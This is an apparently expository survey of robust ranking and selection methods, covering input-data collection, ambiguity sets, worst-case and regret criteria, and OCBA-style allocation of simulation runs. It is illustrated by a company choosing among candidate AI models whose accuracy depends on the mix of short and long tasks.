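c_run and c_data are the prices of one run and one request, and ψᵢ² measures how much an error in the mix affects the comparison between the best candidate and rival i. With two task types, ψᵢ² is w(1 − w) times the squared change in the best candidate's lead over rival i as w, the share of long tasks, goes from 0 to 1. If a change in the mix affects all candidates equally, ψᵢ is zero and the formula allocates nothing to data.

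B trails A by 5 points on short tasks and leads by 10 on long ones, so ψ² for A is 0.24 × 0.15² = 0.0054. If classifying a request cost as much as a run, the company should classify roughly 270 requests and do 3,730 runs. If it cost a hundredth as much, the company should classify about 2,800 requests, which would cost the same as 28 runs. In practice, the company must first estimate these quantities from a small sample. Wu and Zhou reserve a fixed fraction of the budget for this, as they do for the first phase of OCBA.

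Song and Kim (2025), in *Optimizing Input Data Collection for Ranking and Selection*, reach the problem through decay rates. They start with a list of possible mixes and a prior probability for each. As data arrive, they update the probabilities and choose the candidate with the highest probability of being the best. With one source of data, the remaining doubt shrinks at the rate

min over mixes θ of [(β/c) × KL(θ₀, θ) + G(θ)],

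where β is the share of the budget spent on data, c is the price of one observation relative to a run, and θ₀ is the true mix. KL(θ₀, θ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from θ₀ rule out θ. G(θ) is the decay rate of the error from noisy scores, but it counts only for mixes under which the truly best candidate is also the best. Under any other mix it is zero, because accurate scores would still favour the wrong candidate and only data can rule that mix out. At the true mix KL is zero, so only runs can reduce the error there.

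In the example, A is the best choice whenever less than a third of the tasks are long. The divergence between a true share of 40% and a share of one third is 0.0097, so in the long run, every 71 or so additional requests halve the remaining probability that A is best. The list of possible mixes has to be fine enough to include a share close to one third. If the company considered only shares of 20%, 40% and 60%, the nearest mix that favours A would be 20%. The divergence would then be eleven times as large, and the company would collect far too little data. Song and Kim's procedure made the same error in their tests when the list was coarse, and put too much of its budget into runs.

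They tested their procedures on ten simulated candidates with two sources of data, a budget of 4,000 and the same price for runs and data. The version that pooled results from similar mixes spent about half of the budget on data and selected the best candidate 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for a method based on Bayesian optimization. When one source cost twice as much, the figures were 97.4% and 93.5%. The company in the example needs such pooling less, since its averages for short and long tasks already give each model's accuracy under every mix.

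Staff may have only a few hours a day to classify requests, while runs draw on a separate computing budget, and what is left of one can't be used for the other. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Ranking and Selection with Simultaneous Input Data Collection*, give each resource its own budget and spend both at the same time, in stages. In two simulated problems, this did better than Wu and Zhou's procedure, which collects all the data before the main selection runs begin. Working in stages also lets a company with a deadline test models while staff are still reading requests.

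All of these methods need at least some requests from deployment. A company preparing to launch its first product may have none. It can then only specify a range of plausible mixes and look for a model that does well across that range.

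## Ambiguity sets and what counts as best

A company with no customer requests yet may still know something about them, such as that its sales staff expect between 20% and 40% of the tasks to be long. An ambiguity set is a stated collection of distributions, any of which might be the deployed one. Each candidate then has several possible deployed accuracies instead of one, so the company needs a rule for choosing among candidates.

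The usual rule picks the worst-case best, which is the candidate whose lowest mean score over the ambiguity set is highest. If the set covers mixes with 20% to 40% long tasks, the worst-case best is B, whose lowest accuracy is 75%, compared with 74% for A.

### A list of plausible distributions

Fan and colleagues apply this rule to ranking and selection, with a finite list of m distributions as the ambiguity set. With k candidates there are k × m scenarios, each pairing one candidate with one distribution. If μᵢⱼ is candidate i's mean under distribution j, the aim is to find the candidate with the highest value of

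min over j of μᵢⱼ.

They build the list by fitting distributions to data. Someone simulating a hospital may have 50 recorded operation times that a gamma and a lognormal distribution both fit well, although very long operations are more common under the lognormal. The user fits each family of distributions by maximum likelihood and then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between the fitted cumulative distribution and that of the data. Every family that the test does not reject at the 5% level stays on the list. With less data, the test rejects fewer families, so the list is longer.

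A company can treat the share of long tasks in the same way. If it has read 50 requests, 20 of them long, and tests every possible share at the 5% level, it can't reject shares between about 28% and 54%. A and B perform equally well when one third of tasks are long, so some shares in this range favour A and others favour B. With 500 requests, 200 of them long, the range shrinks to between 36% and 44%, and B is the best model throughout.

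Fan and colleagues keep only one fitted distribution from each family, so their sets leave out uncertainty about the parameters. They call that uncertainty equally important and leave it to later research. It is the main problem for the company, because the share of long tasks is a parameter.

Their PCS is measured against the worst-case best candidate. A selection counts as correct if the chosen candidate's lowest mean over the set is within a preset distance of the highest lowest mean among all candidates, whether or not the procedure identified each candidate's worst distribution. With mixes of 20% and 40% in the set and a preset distance below one point, the correct selection is B, even if customers then bring 20% long tasks and A would serve them better. A PCS of 95% is a 95% chance of choosing B, which may differ from the chance of choosing the best model for the customers.

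The PCS also takes the set as given, so it does not account for the roughly one-in-twenty chance that a test at the 5% level rejects the true share. If the company adds the two error rates, it can be only 90% sure both that its set contains the true mix and that it has chosen the worst-case best from that set.

### A queue and an operating room

Fan and colleagues tested the approach on a service desk with up to ten servers, where customers may give up waiting. The cost combines lost customers, waiting time and staff. Service times followed a lognormal distribution, but the decision-maker saw only 50 or 500 of them and fitted lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions. The robust approach chose the number of servers with the lowest worst-case cost over the distributions that passed the test. The usual approach treated the best-fitting distribution as the true one.

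The table shows average costs relative to the robust choice, with 50 observations. The spread is the standard deviation of log service time.

| Spread of service times | Choice with the true distribution known | Best-fitting distribution | Best-fitting distribution, when it was from the wrong family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.7% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| 2 | −3.6% | +1.6% | +9.1% |
| 3 | −7.4% | +5.3% | +31.3% |

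The best-fitting distribution came from the wrong family in 17% to 18% of the 1,000 repetitions. At the largest spread, this happened in 17.3% of repetitions, and the two approaches' costs differed by 31.3% in those cases. Multiplying the two figures gives 5.4%, which is the whole average difference. The approaches therefore cost about the same when the best fit came from the right family, so the robust one protected against a wrong fit at almost no extra cost. With 500 observations, the best fit was always from the right family and the average costs differed by less than 0.1%. The test favoured the robust approach in one respect, because the lognormal family passed in every repetition and the set always included it.

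The hospital example used records of caesarean sections at a large hospital in Anhui Province, China. Four obstetricians each perform one operation in the same room, and the planner chooses one of the 24 orders to keep waiting and overtime low. Fan and colleagues drew 20%, 50% or 80% of each doctor's records, fitted six families of distributions to the sample and kept those that passed, usually three or four per doctor. Combining the fitted distributions across the four doctors gave a set of roughly 100 to 200 joint distributions, or 2,400 to 4,800 scenarios when each was paired with all 24 orders. They then calculated the cost of each chosen order using the complete records.

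For every sample size, the robust order had a lower average cost and lower costs on bad days than orders based on the best-fitting distributions, the raw sample, or a common rule that schedules the most predictable operations first. Its cost also varied least from sample to sample. The common rule's cost at the 70th and 80th percentiles was in some cases more than 10% higher than the robust order's. This is a harder test than the queue because no fitted curve reproduces the complete records exactly, so the set did not contain the true distribution.

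The gains are likely to be much smaller when choosing between A and B. In the queue, choosing the wrong family could raise costs by nearly a third, whereas here a wrong guess about the share of long tasks, between 20% and 40%, loses at most two points of accuracy.

### Ranges of task mixes

The company's staff gave a range for the share of long tasks, which contains infinitely many mixes. To find each candidate's lowest accuracy, the company needs to check only the two ends of the range, because accuracy is a straight-line function of that share and so is lowest at one end.

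With more than two types, a candidate's accuracy is lowest at a corner of the set. Suppose there are three types, each making up at least 20% of the tasks. The remaining 40% can be split among them in any way, and the three corners are the mixes that give all of it to one type. A candidate's worst mix is the corner that gives the 40% to the type it does worst on.

Candidates can have different worst mixes. The four models all do worse on long tasks, so their accuracy is lowest when 40% of tasks are long. But the fifth model, which Successive Rejects would probably drop, is much better on long tasks than on short ones, so its accuracy is lowest at the other end of the range, where 20% of tasks are long and it scores 70%.

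### Balls around the tested distribution

Some users cannot name the types that might shift. They can instead allow every distribution within a certain distance of the tested one, which researchers call a ball. The distance is often the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x)),

and the set contains every Q for which it is at most a radius ρ. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, use such a ball to learn rules that choose an action for each customer and hold up in a new market. A direct search for the worst distribution would have to cover every possible reweighting of the items. The dual formula reduces it to a search over a single positive number t. If Y is the score, its lowest mean over the ball is the largest value over t of

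−t log E_P[exp(−Y/t)] − tρ.

E_P is an average over the tested distribution, so the company can estimate it from its runs. At the best t, the worst distribution multiplies each item's tested probability by a factor proportional to exp(−Y/t), which shifts weight towards low-scoring items.

For success-or-failure scores, ranking candidates by their worst case over the ball gives the same order as ranking them by tested accuracy. If a candidate's tested accuracy is p, the average inside the formula's logarithm is 1 − p(1 − e^(−1/t)). For every t, a higher p lowers this average and raises the expression being maximized, so the maximum over t also rises with p. If the radius is large enough, several candidates have a worst case of zero and tie.

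Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove this for all f-divergences, including KL, in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* They trace the problem to letting each item be reweighted separately. Each model's worst distribution gives more weight to the items that model fails, so A and B are compared on different mixes of tasks.

In the table, the ball over items allows any reweighting of individual items, while the ball over types allows only the shares of short and long tasks to change. A radius of 0.105 is just large enough to include a mix with 40% long tasks.

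| Candidate | Tested accuracy | Ball over items, radius 0.02 | Ball over items, radius 0.105 | Ball over types, radius 0.105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.716 | 0.600 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.694 | 0.575 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.649 | 0.526 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.501 | 0.373 | 0.58 |

The larger ball over items includes the mix at which B is better, but A still ranks first. The ball's lower bound on A's accuracy is also 14 points below A's actual accuracy at 40% long tasks.

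Other ways of measuring distance don't help. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) describes a set that is easier to interpret, which contains every subpopulation making up at least a fraction α of the tested distribution. With α = 0.5, this set includes the mix with 40% long tasks, which consists of all the long tasks in the test and three eighths of the short ones. For success-or-failure scores, a candidate's accuracy on its worst half of the items is 1 − (1 − p)/0.5, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0.60 for A and 0.56 for B, which again ranks them in the same order as the test.

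Partial-credit scores can change the ranking, but for a questionable reason. A model that scored exactly 0.78 on every item would keep that mean under any reweighting and would beat A's 0.716. It would rank higher under the ball because its scores are even, regardless of which tasks customers bring.

To affect the choice, the set has to restrict how the distribution can shift. Hu and colleagues let only the shares of stated categories change. Users can group items by class or by the time and place of collection, since items collected together are likely to become more or less common together. If the squared relative changes in the shares, averaged over the test, may not exceed ρ, and ρ is small enough to keep every share above zero, a candidate's worst-case mean is

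tested mean − √ρ × (standard deviation of its accuracy across types).

With each task type weighted by its share of the test, the standard deviation is 0.12 for A and 0.06 for B. A shift to 40% long tasks corresponds to ρ = 0.25, and the formula gives 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.74 for A and 0.75 for B. B scores higher than A when ρ exceeds one ninth, which corresponds to long tasks making up more than one third of all tasks.

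Hu and colleagues also trained classifiers to do well in the worst case over each kind of set. On a letter-recognition problem, ordinary training gave an error of 36.6% under the worst shift in class shares. Training against the ball over items lowered this error only to 34.7%. Training against shifts in the shares lowered it to 22.5% but raised the error on the original distribution from 14.3% to 19.3%.

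Alternatively, the company can keep the ball over items and take the difference between two candidates' scores on each item, so that both face the same distribution. If only A solves 6% of the items and only B solves another 4%, a ball of radius 0.002 is enough to erase A's lead. Confidence sets can use these pairwise differences.

A ball over items is still useful for checking the chosen model, because it covers changes within a type, such as a shift toward harder long tasks, which a set of mixes leaves out. But it can only reweight tasks that are in the test. Duchi and Namkoong mention Wasserstein balls, which are defined by how far probability has to move between items. These can include new items but are harder to compute with.

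### Choosing the size of the set

Duchi and Namkoong consider how to choose the divergence and radius an important open question. As a rough guide, they suggest holding back several differing groups of data and choosing the settings that do best on the worst group. Blanchet and colleagues estimate the radius from differences between places where data already exist, such as the cities in a study of voter turnout. A company could likewise estimate it from how much the share of long tasks varied between its earlier products.

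Blanchet and colleagues also suggest treating robustness as insurance. The user decides how much performance to give up, then takes the largest set whose best worst-case score is within that amount of the best score without a shift. In the example, that best score is A's 80%. If the company accepts a reduction of five points, it can extend the range to 40% long tasks, where B scores at least 75%. If nothing shifts, the company gives up only two points, because B scores 78% on the tested mix.

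### Worst case, regret or average

Once the ambiguity set is agreed, a company can compare candidates by worst-case accuracy, by regret, or by average accuracy over the set. A candidate's regret under a distribution is the best accuracy available under that distribution minus the candidate's own accuracy, and minimax regret chooses the candidate whose largest regret over the set is smallest. *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (2026), a study of capacity planning, notes that the worst-case and regret criteria can use the same ambiguity set and differ only in what they measure, so the company can calculate both from the same estimates.

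| Candidate | Accuracy at 20% long | Accuracy at 40% long | Lowest accuracy | Largest regret | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 | **0.01** | **0.770** |
| B | 0.78 | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.02 | 0.765 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.720 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.590 |

The worst-case rule selects B, while the regret and average rules select A. All three reject C and D, which trail both A and B at either mix. *Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on decision theory, calls a preference objectively rational if the preferred option is at least as good under every prior probability in the set. Preferring A to C meets this standard, but the choice between A and B depends on one's attitude to uncertainty.

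The argument for judging options by their worst case starts with Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 observation that many people would rather bet on an urn they know to be half red and half black than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn explains this preference. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) shows that the preference can still be consistent. A person whose preferences satisfy the paper's axioms acts as if comparing options by their lowest expected utility over a set of priors. One axiom requires that mixing two options with the same certain outcome does not change which one the person prefers. For example, if the company prefers B to A, it must still prefer B when half of its requests go to another system that is right 90% of the time on any mix of requests.

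The theorem shows that a cautious company can be consistent, but it gives no reason to be cautious or to use one set over another. Judging models by their worst case suits a company that has promised its customers 75% accuracy, since only B reaches 75% at both mixes.

A weakness of this rule is that a distribution on which every candidate does badly can decide the choice alone. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary tasks and 10% on very hard ones, and another scores 60% and 11%. If deployment could bring either kind of task, the second model has the better worst case by one point, so the rule selects it despite its 20-point deficit on ordinary tasks. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, construct a similar case in which unavoidable noise dominates one of two distributions. The option with the best worst case has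 a maximum regret of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for the alternative. Minimizing the maximum regret avoids the problem because regret measures how far a candidate falls short of the best one on each distribution, which excludes losses that no candidate could avoid.

Minimizing regret can also lower worst-case performance only slightly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a seller who must order stock before knowing the demand. Minimizing the largest regret, instead of maximizing worst-case profit, reduced that regret by much more than it lowered worst-case profit. By contrast, choosing A over B lowers regret and worst-case accuracy equally, by one point each.

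A more serious objection to regret is that adding a candidate nobody would choose can change the decision. Adding the fifth model, which scores 70.2% at 20% long tasks and 76.4% at 40%, raises A's largest regret from 1 point to 2.4 because a better model is now available at 40%. B's largest regret stays at 2, so the minimax-regret choice switches from A to B. The fifth model is not the choice because its regret at 20% is nearly 10 points. The lowest accuracies and averages of A and B don't change.

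Minimax regret can also give less protection than using no robust method, as Kurtz and van Parys (2026) point out in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*. Suppose the company's best guess is that 35% of tasks will be long, but the share could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. B is slightly better at 35%, so a company that trusted its guess would choose B. Minimax regret favours A, because B would lose 3.5 points at 10% and A would lose only 2.5 at 50%. Yet both models do worst at 50%, where A scores 71% and B 73.5%, so minimax regret picks the model with the lower worst-case score.

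Averaging accounts for how likely each mix is. Fan and colleagues discuss Bayesian model averaging, which weights each plausible distribution by the probability that it is the true one. Stephen Chick proposed it for simulation in 2001. Because accuracy changes linearly with the share of long tasks, the average depends only on the expected share. A wins if the expected share is below one third, which is the case if the company thinks a 40% mix is less than twice as likely as a 20% mix. However, the company may have no basis for these probabilities, and equal weights are also an assumption.

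Fan and colleagues advise decision-makers to consider both the worst case and the average, and don't claim that the worst case is the better criterion. A company that will deploy many products and can absorb a poor result in one of them has good reason to average. The worst case is more relevant for a single product with a contractual minimum.

### When the set is too wide or misses the deployed distribution

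A company that knows very little might allow any share of long tasks from 0% to 100%. The worst case for each of the four models is then a deployment with only long tasks, so the tested accuracy on short tasks no longer matters. B has the highest worst-case accuracy, at 66%, followed by C at 58% and A at 56%. The company would rank A behind C, although A is better whenever long tasks make up less than 80% of the mix. B's guarantee would be only 66%, although it scores 78% on the tested mix. Kurtz and van Parys call a guarantee vacuous when the set is so wide that the bound is useless, which often happens when a prediction has no reliable margin of error.

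Their alternative considers every size of set up to some maximum. For each size, they compare a decision's worst case with the best worst case that any decision could achieve, and they choose the decision whose largest shortfall across sizes is smallest. Suppose the company considers ranges that start at 20% long tasks and end anywhere up to 60%. B's largest shortfall is two points, when the range contains only 20%. A's is four points, when the range extends to 60%, so the method selects B. It would select A if the company considered only ranges ending at or below 46%. The choice still depends on the maximum, but the method takes into account the narrow ranges as well as the widest one.

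A set that is too narrow gives false assurance. If the company allows for between 10% and 30% long tasks, A has the best worst-case accuracy, at 77%. If 40% of customers' tasks then turn out to be long, A's accuracy is 74% and B would have been the better choice. More runs would not correct this, because B is not the better model under any mix in the set. A new type of task causes a similar failure even if the range for long tasks is right. If a tenth of the requests involve a language that the test did not cover, the test results set no lower limit on the chosen model's accuracy on those requests.

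## Dividing runs across an ambiguity set

A company that wants the candidate with the best worst-case performance has to test k candidates under m distributions, for a total of km scenarios. If the company in the example allows for 20%, 40% or 60% long tasks, its four candidates give 12 scenarios, and an equal split of the 4,000 runs gives each about 333.

| Candidate | 20% long tasks | 40% long tasks | 60% long tasks |
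|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.74 | **0.68** |
| B | **0.78** | **0.75** | **0.72** |
| C | 0.74 | 0.70 | **0.66** |
| D | 0.60 | 0.58 | **0.56** |

B has the highest worst-case accuracy, 0.72, and the six accuracies in bold are enough to show this. A, C and D all fall below 0.72 when 60% of tasks are long, so their worst cases are lower than B's whatever their accuracy on the other mixes. The company needs all three of B's accuracies, because A would be the better choice if any of them were below 0.68.

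### Two bounds on the error

After the last run, the company chooses the candidate whose lowest observed average is highest. As in ordinary OCBA, the exact probability of a wrong choice has no simple formula, so researchers divide the runs to minimize an upper bound on it.

Let b be the worst-case best candidate and x̄ᵢⱼ the observed average of candidate i under distribution j. Number the distributions separately for each candidate, so that distribution 1 is always the one on which that candidate's true mean is lowest. If the company wrongly chooses a rival i, at least one of b's averages must lie below all of i's averages, and therefore below x̄ᵢ₁. Adding up the ways this can happen gives

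PICS ≤ Σ P(x̄_bj < x̄ᵢ₁), summed over all rivals i and all distributions j.

The sum has m(k − 1) terms. Gao and colleagues used it in 2017 to derive the R-OCBA procedure. *New Additive OCBA Procedures for Robust Ranking and Selection* (Wan, Li and Hong, 2024) calls the bound multiplicative.

Fan and colleagues had derived a bound with fewer terms by first asking whether b's truly worst scenario also has b's lowest observed average. If it does not, they count the outcome as an error, even though b may still be chosen. This adds m − 1 comparisons, one for each of b's other scenarios. If it does, b's lowest average is x̄_b1, and rival i can be chosen only if x̄_b1 < x̄ᵢ₁, which adds k − 1 comparisons. Together,

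PICS ≤ Σ P(x̄_b1 < x̄ᵢ₁) + Σ P(x̄_bj < x̄_b1),

where the first sum runs over the rivals and the second over b's other distributions. This additive bound has k + m − 2 terms. The example has five terms under the additive bound and nine under the multiplicative one. With 20 candidates and 20 distributions, the numbers are 38 and 380.

Fan and colleagues needed the additive bound for a fixed-confidence procedure, which divides the permitted error equally among the comparisons. They compared it with a cruder bound that counts any failure to single out b's worst scenario as an error and requires km − 1 comparisons. With ten candidates, ten distributions and a permitted error of 5%, each comparison may go wrong 0.28% of the time under the additive bound and 0.05% under the cruder one. Meeting the stricter limit takes about 40% more runs if the first stage is large. They still used the cruder bound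 in their sequential procedure, because that procedure discards scenarios as it runs and might discard a rival's truly worst one early.

### From the additive bound to ordinary OCBA

Every comparison in the additive bound involves x̄_b1, so the bound has the same form as the Bonferroni sum in ordinary selection, with b's worst scenario as the best candidate and k + m − 2 other scenarios as its rivals. Wan and colleagues apply the OCBA formula to these k + m − 1 scenarios. Each rival's gap is the absolute difference between its mean and μ_b1. The remaining (k − 1)(m − 1) scenarios do not appear in the bound and get no runs.

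In the example, B at 60% long tasks is the reference. B at 40% is three points away and has a weight of 0.1875/0.03² = 208, while A at 60% is four points away and has a weight of 0.2176/0.04² = 136. The formula gives about 1,453 of the 4,000 runs to B at 60%, 1,144 to B at 40% and 262 to B at 20%. A, C and D get about 747, 342 and 53 runs, all at 60%.

So more than a third of the budget goes to B at 20% and 40%, mostly to establish that neither is B's worst mix, which the company doesn't need to know. If B scored 0.70 at 40% and 0.72 at 60%, the company would be wrong about B's worst mix but would still choose B over A, which scored 0.68. It needs only enough runs on the easier mixes to rule out a very low accuracy there.

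The next table compares four ways of dividing the runs, using the true accuracies and the normal approximation. In the equal split, the other 2,000 runs go to the six scenarios not in the table.

| Division | B at 60% | B at 40% | B at 20% | A at 60% | C at 60% | D at 60% | Additive bound | Multiplicative bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 40% | 21% |
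| Additive OCBA formula | 1,453 | 1,144 | 262 | 747 | 342 | 53 | 11% | 6.1% |
| Smallest additive bound | 1,370 | 940 | 370 | 770 | 450 | 100 | 10% | 3.8% |
| Smallest multiplicative bound | 1,280 | 440 | 210 | 1,290 | 660 | 120 | 15% | 2.1% |

Both bounds are upper limits on the same error, and here the multiplicative bound is much lower even though it has more terms. Its additional terms compare B's better scenarios with the rivals' worst ones, and these gaps are wide, so they add little. Wan and colleagues expect the additive bound to be tighter when there are many candidates and distributions. That is plausible if many rivals are close, since each additional scenario of B adds a term for every rival to the multiplicative bound and only one term to the additive bound.

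The additive formula has a more serious weakness when the set contains similar distributions. Suppose the company adds a mix with 59% long tasks. B's accuracy there is 0.7215, only 0.15 percentage points above its accuracy at 60%. The formula would allocate all but about ten of the 4,000 runs to distinguishing these two scenarios. If two of b's scenarios tied for worst, the formula would divide by zero.

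### The AR-OCBA procedure

Wan and colleagues' procedure, AR-OCBA, applies the formula to running estimates, as ordinary OCBA does.

1. Give every one of the km scenarios n₀ runs and compute its average and variance.
2. Find each candidate's lowest-scoring scenario. The current leader is the candidate whose lowest average is highest.
3. List the leader's m scenarios and the lowest-scoring scenario of every other candidate.
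4. Apply the OCBA formula to this list, with the leader's lowest-scoring scenario as the reference, to get a target number of runs for each scenario.
5. Divide a batch of Δ runs among the scenarios below their targets, in proportion to how far below they are.
6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the leader.

A common alternative to the proportional rule in step 5 gives the whole batch to the scenario furthest below its target. Wan and colleagues tested both rules on 20 candidates and five distributions, with batches of 20 runs. The alternative had a much lower PCS than the proportional rule and sometimes did worse than an equal split over all 100 scenarios. They attribute this to its greediness, since other scenarios that also need runs get none. If the procedure has wrongly identified some rival's worst scenario, all 20 runs may go to a scenario that should have had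 none.

They then compared AR-OCBA with R-OCBA and with R-UCB, a method based on confidence limits. One series of tests used 20, 100 and 200 candidates with five distributions, and the other used 5, 20 and 50 distributions with 20 candidates. They estimated each PCS from 4,000 repetitions. AR-OCBA did best throughout. Its lead over R-OCBA was slight with 20 candidates and five distributions, and widened as either number grew.

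AR-OCBA also did best on an inventory problem with 143 restocking policies and nine possible distributions of demand, for a total of 1,287 scenarios. Batch size hardly affected the results. Wan and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 initial runs per scenario.

These results don't settle which bound is better for dividing runs. In the smallest of the artificial problems with equal variances, the additive formula would give about 91% of the runs to the best candidate's scenarios, given the true values. But the scores had a standard deviation of 16, and the best candidate's worst-case mean was only 0.5 better than the next-best candidate's. Each average over 20 runs had a standard error of 3.6, so the gaps the procedure estimated were mostly noise.

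The initial runs also limit the savings. With 200 candidates, five distributions and 20 initial runs per scenario, the first phase takes 20,000 runs before the procedure can concentrate on particular scenarios. In the four-model example, it would take only 240.

In *Efficient Dynamic Allocation Policy for Robust Ranking and Selection under Stochastic Control Framework*, Xiao and Wei (2023) argue that R-OCBA can perform poorly when means are close and the budget is small, because its rule assumes known means and variances. Their Bayesian procedure selects each run by how much that run alone is expected to raise an approximation of PCS. Its shares converge to the optimal ones of Gao and colleagues. The practical version assumes normal scores with known variances.

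### The fewest scenarios a procedure must keep testing

In ordinary selection, a procedure is guaranteed to find the best candidate eventually only if it keeps testing every candidate. AR-OCBA appeared to neglect most scenarios, so Wan and colleagues doubted whether it would always find the candidate with the best worst-case performance, however large the budget. *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection* (Li, Wan and Hong, 2026) shows that a procedure can neglect most scenarios and still find that candidate.

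A procedure is consistent if its PCS tends to 1 as the budget grows, for every possible set of means. The lower bound applies to any consistent procedure that doesn't know the means in advance. As the budget grows without limit, the number of runs must also grow without limit on all m scenarios for the best candidate and on at least one scenario for each of the other k − 1 candidates, which makes at least k + m − 1 candidate-scenario pairs. The proof assumes a unique second-best candidate.

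The best candidate and its rivals differ because one bad distribution is enough to disqualify a candidate. Suppose the procedure had some chance of stopping its tests of B at 20% long tasks after a limited number of runs. Now suppose B's accuracy at 20% were instead 0.50, with all other means unchanged. The few runs at 20% could, by chance, look the same in both cases. The procedure would then still choose B with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero, although A is now the better choice.

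For D to be the best candidate, by contrast, its accuracy would have to exceed 0.72 on all three mixes, so continued testing on any one of them is enough to rule D out.

### Additive allocation, round by round

Li and colleagues then give a procedure, called additive allocation, that meets this lower bound exactly. It starts with one run on every scenario, then repeats two steps.

In each round, the procedure finds the current leader as AR-OCBA does. It then makes one run on each of the leader's m scenarios (the m-step) and one on the lowest-scoring scenario of each of the other k − 1 candidates (the k-step). At the end, the company chooses the candidate that has led in the most rounds. In the example, the budget left after 12 initial runs is enough for 664 rounds of six runs each. With a single distribution, the procedure reduces to an equal split.

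The two steps correct opposite errors. Suppose A had lucky early scores at 60% long tasks and now leads. The m-step tests A on every mix, including 60%, so A's average there falls towards 0.68. B may be behind because of unlucky scores on one mix. That mix has B's lowest average, so the k-step tests B there and the average rises.

To bound the error, Li and colleagues pick a boundary c between the two highest worst-case means, such as 0.70 in the example. Each of B's running averages eventually stays above c, and A's running average at 60% eventually stays below it. They define a running average's last exit time as the number of runs after which it stays on the correct side of c. That time depends only on the sequence of scores, not on when the procedure collects them.

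Let S be the sum of the last exit times of all of B's scenarios and, for each rival, the shortest last exit time among its scenarios. A rival can lead in two situations:

- B's lowest average is above c, and the rival's is higher still. Every round in which the rival leads adds a run to all its scenarios. Once it has led as often as its shortest last exit time, one of its averages is permanently below c.
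- B's lowest average is below c. The k-step then adds a run to that scenario of B, and this can happen no more often than the scenario's last exit time.

Rivals therefore lead in at most S rounds, and B leads most often if the number of rounds exceeds 2S. For normal scores, the chance that a last exit time exceeds r is at most 2 exp(−rd²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between the scenario's mean and c. Combining these chances gives

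PICS ≤ Σ 2^Mᵢ exp(−r Σ (c − μᵢⱼ)²/(2σᵢⱼ²)) + Σ 2 exp(−r(μ_bj − c)²/(2σ_bj²)).

The first outer sum covers the rivals, and its inner sum covers the Mᵢ distributions on which rival i's mean is below c. The last sum covers all of b's scenarios. The number r is roughly N/(2(k + m − 1)²), so the bound shrinks exponentially as the budget grows. According to Li and colleagues, no earlier sequential procedure for this problem had such a bound.

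The bound is too loose to be useful for the company's test. With 4,000 runs, r is 55 and the bound is above 1. Lowering it to 5% would take more than 300,000 runs. In simulations with ten candidates and five distributions, repeated 800,000 times, the error did fall exponentially, and considerably faster than under an equal split over the 50 scenarios.

### A losing candidate's worst scenario

The k-step always tests a candidate in the scenario where it currently looks worst. Li and colleagues prove that the k-step settles on a single scenario for each losing candidate, but this may not be the scenario where the candidate actually performs worst.

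A losing candidate leads only finitely many times, and after that it receives runs only from the k-step. Suppose that, from then on, the running average of one of its scenarios has a higher peak than that of another. If the procedure keeps testing the first scenario, its average eventually reaches that peak and is then higher than any average the second will reach. The first scenario can never be the lowest again, so it gets no more runs. Therefore, at most one of the candidate's scenarios can be tested indefinitely.

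The procedure may stop testing a model in its true worst scenario. If D does unusually well in its first run at 60% long tasks and badly at 20%, the procedure may go on testing D at 20%. D's accuracy there is 0.60, still far below B's 0.72, so D stays out of contention even though the company never learns that D does worse at 60%.

Such a mistake can last only if the candidate still looks worse than B on that mix. D falls below 0.72 on all three mixes, C at 40% and 60%, and A only at 60%. If the procedure kept testing A at 40%, A's lowest average would approach 0.74 and A would take the lead. The m-step would then test A at 60% as well, revealing its lower score there.

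In two simulated tests with about a million runs each, only 14 of the 50 scenarios (k + m − 1) received a substantial number of runs. Most of one losing candidate's runs went to its third-worst scenario in one test and its second-worst in the other. The procedure chose correctly both times. At very large budgets, R-OCBA and AR-OCBA also concentrated on 14 scenarios, but usually not on the losing candidates' truly worst ones, contrary to what the formulas behind them prescribe.

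### Other rules for the two steps, and what remains unproved

Additive allocation divides runs equally within each step, which wastes runs when some scenarios are already clear. Li and colleagues propose general additive allocation, which lets users insert an existing selection rule, such as OCBA, into either step. The rule must be one for finding the lowest mean in the m-step and the highest in the k-step. R-OCBA and AR-OCBA use roughly the same idea, but with one OCBA rule for both steps.

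The general version is also consistent and also ends up testing exactly k + m − 1 scenarios, provided the inserted rules explore enough. A candidate that keeps leading must get unlimited runs on all its scenarios, and a candidate that keeps appearing in the k-step must keep getting runs. Users can ensure this by ignoring the scores in a small fraction of allocations, such as 10%. The proof also requires that each scenario get at most one run per k-step.

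In tests on normally distributed scores, the general versions did better than an equal split, R-UCB and plain additive allocation. The best results nearly always came from top-two Thompson sampling, which draws plausible means at random and tests one of the two scenarios that rank highest. One run per step worked better than larger batches. R-OCBA also did well on normally distributed scores but sometimes did worse than R-UCB on a queueing problem.

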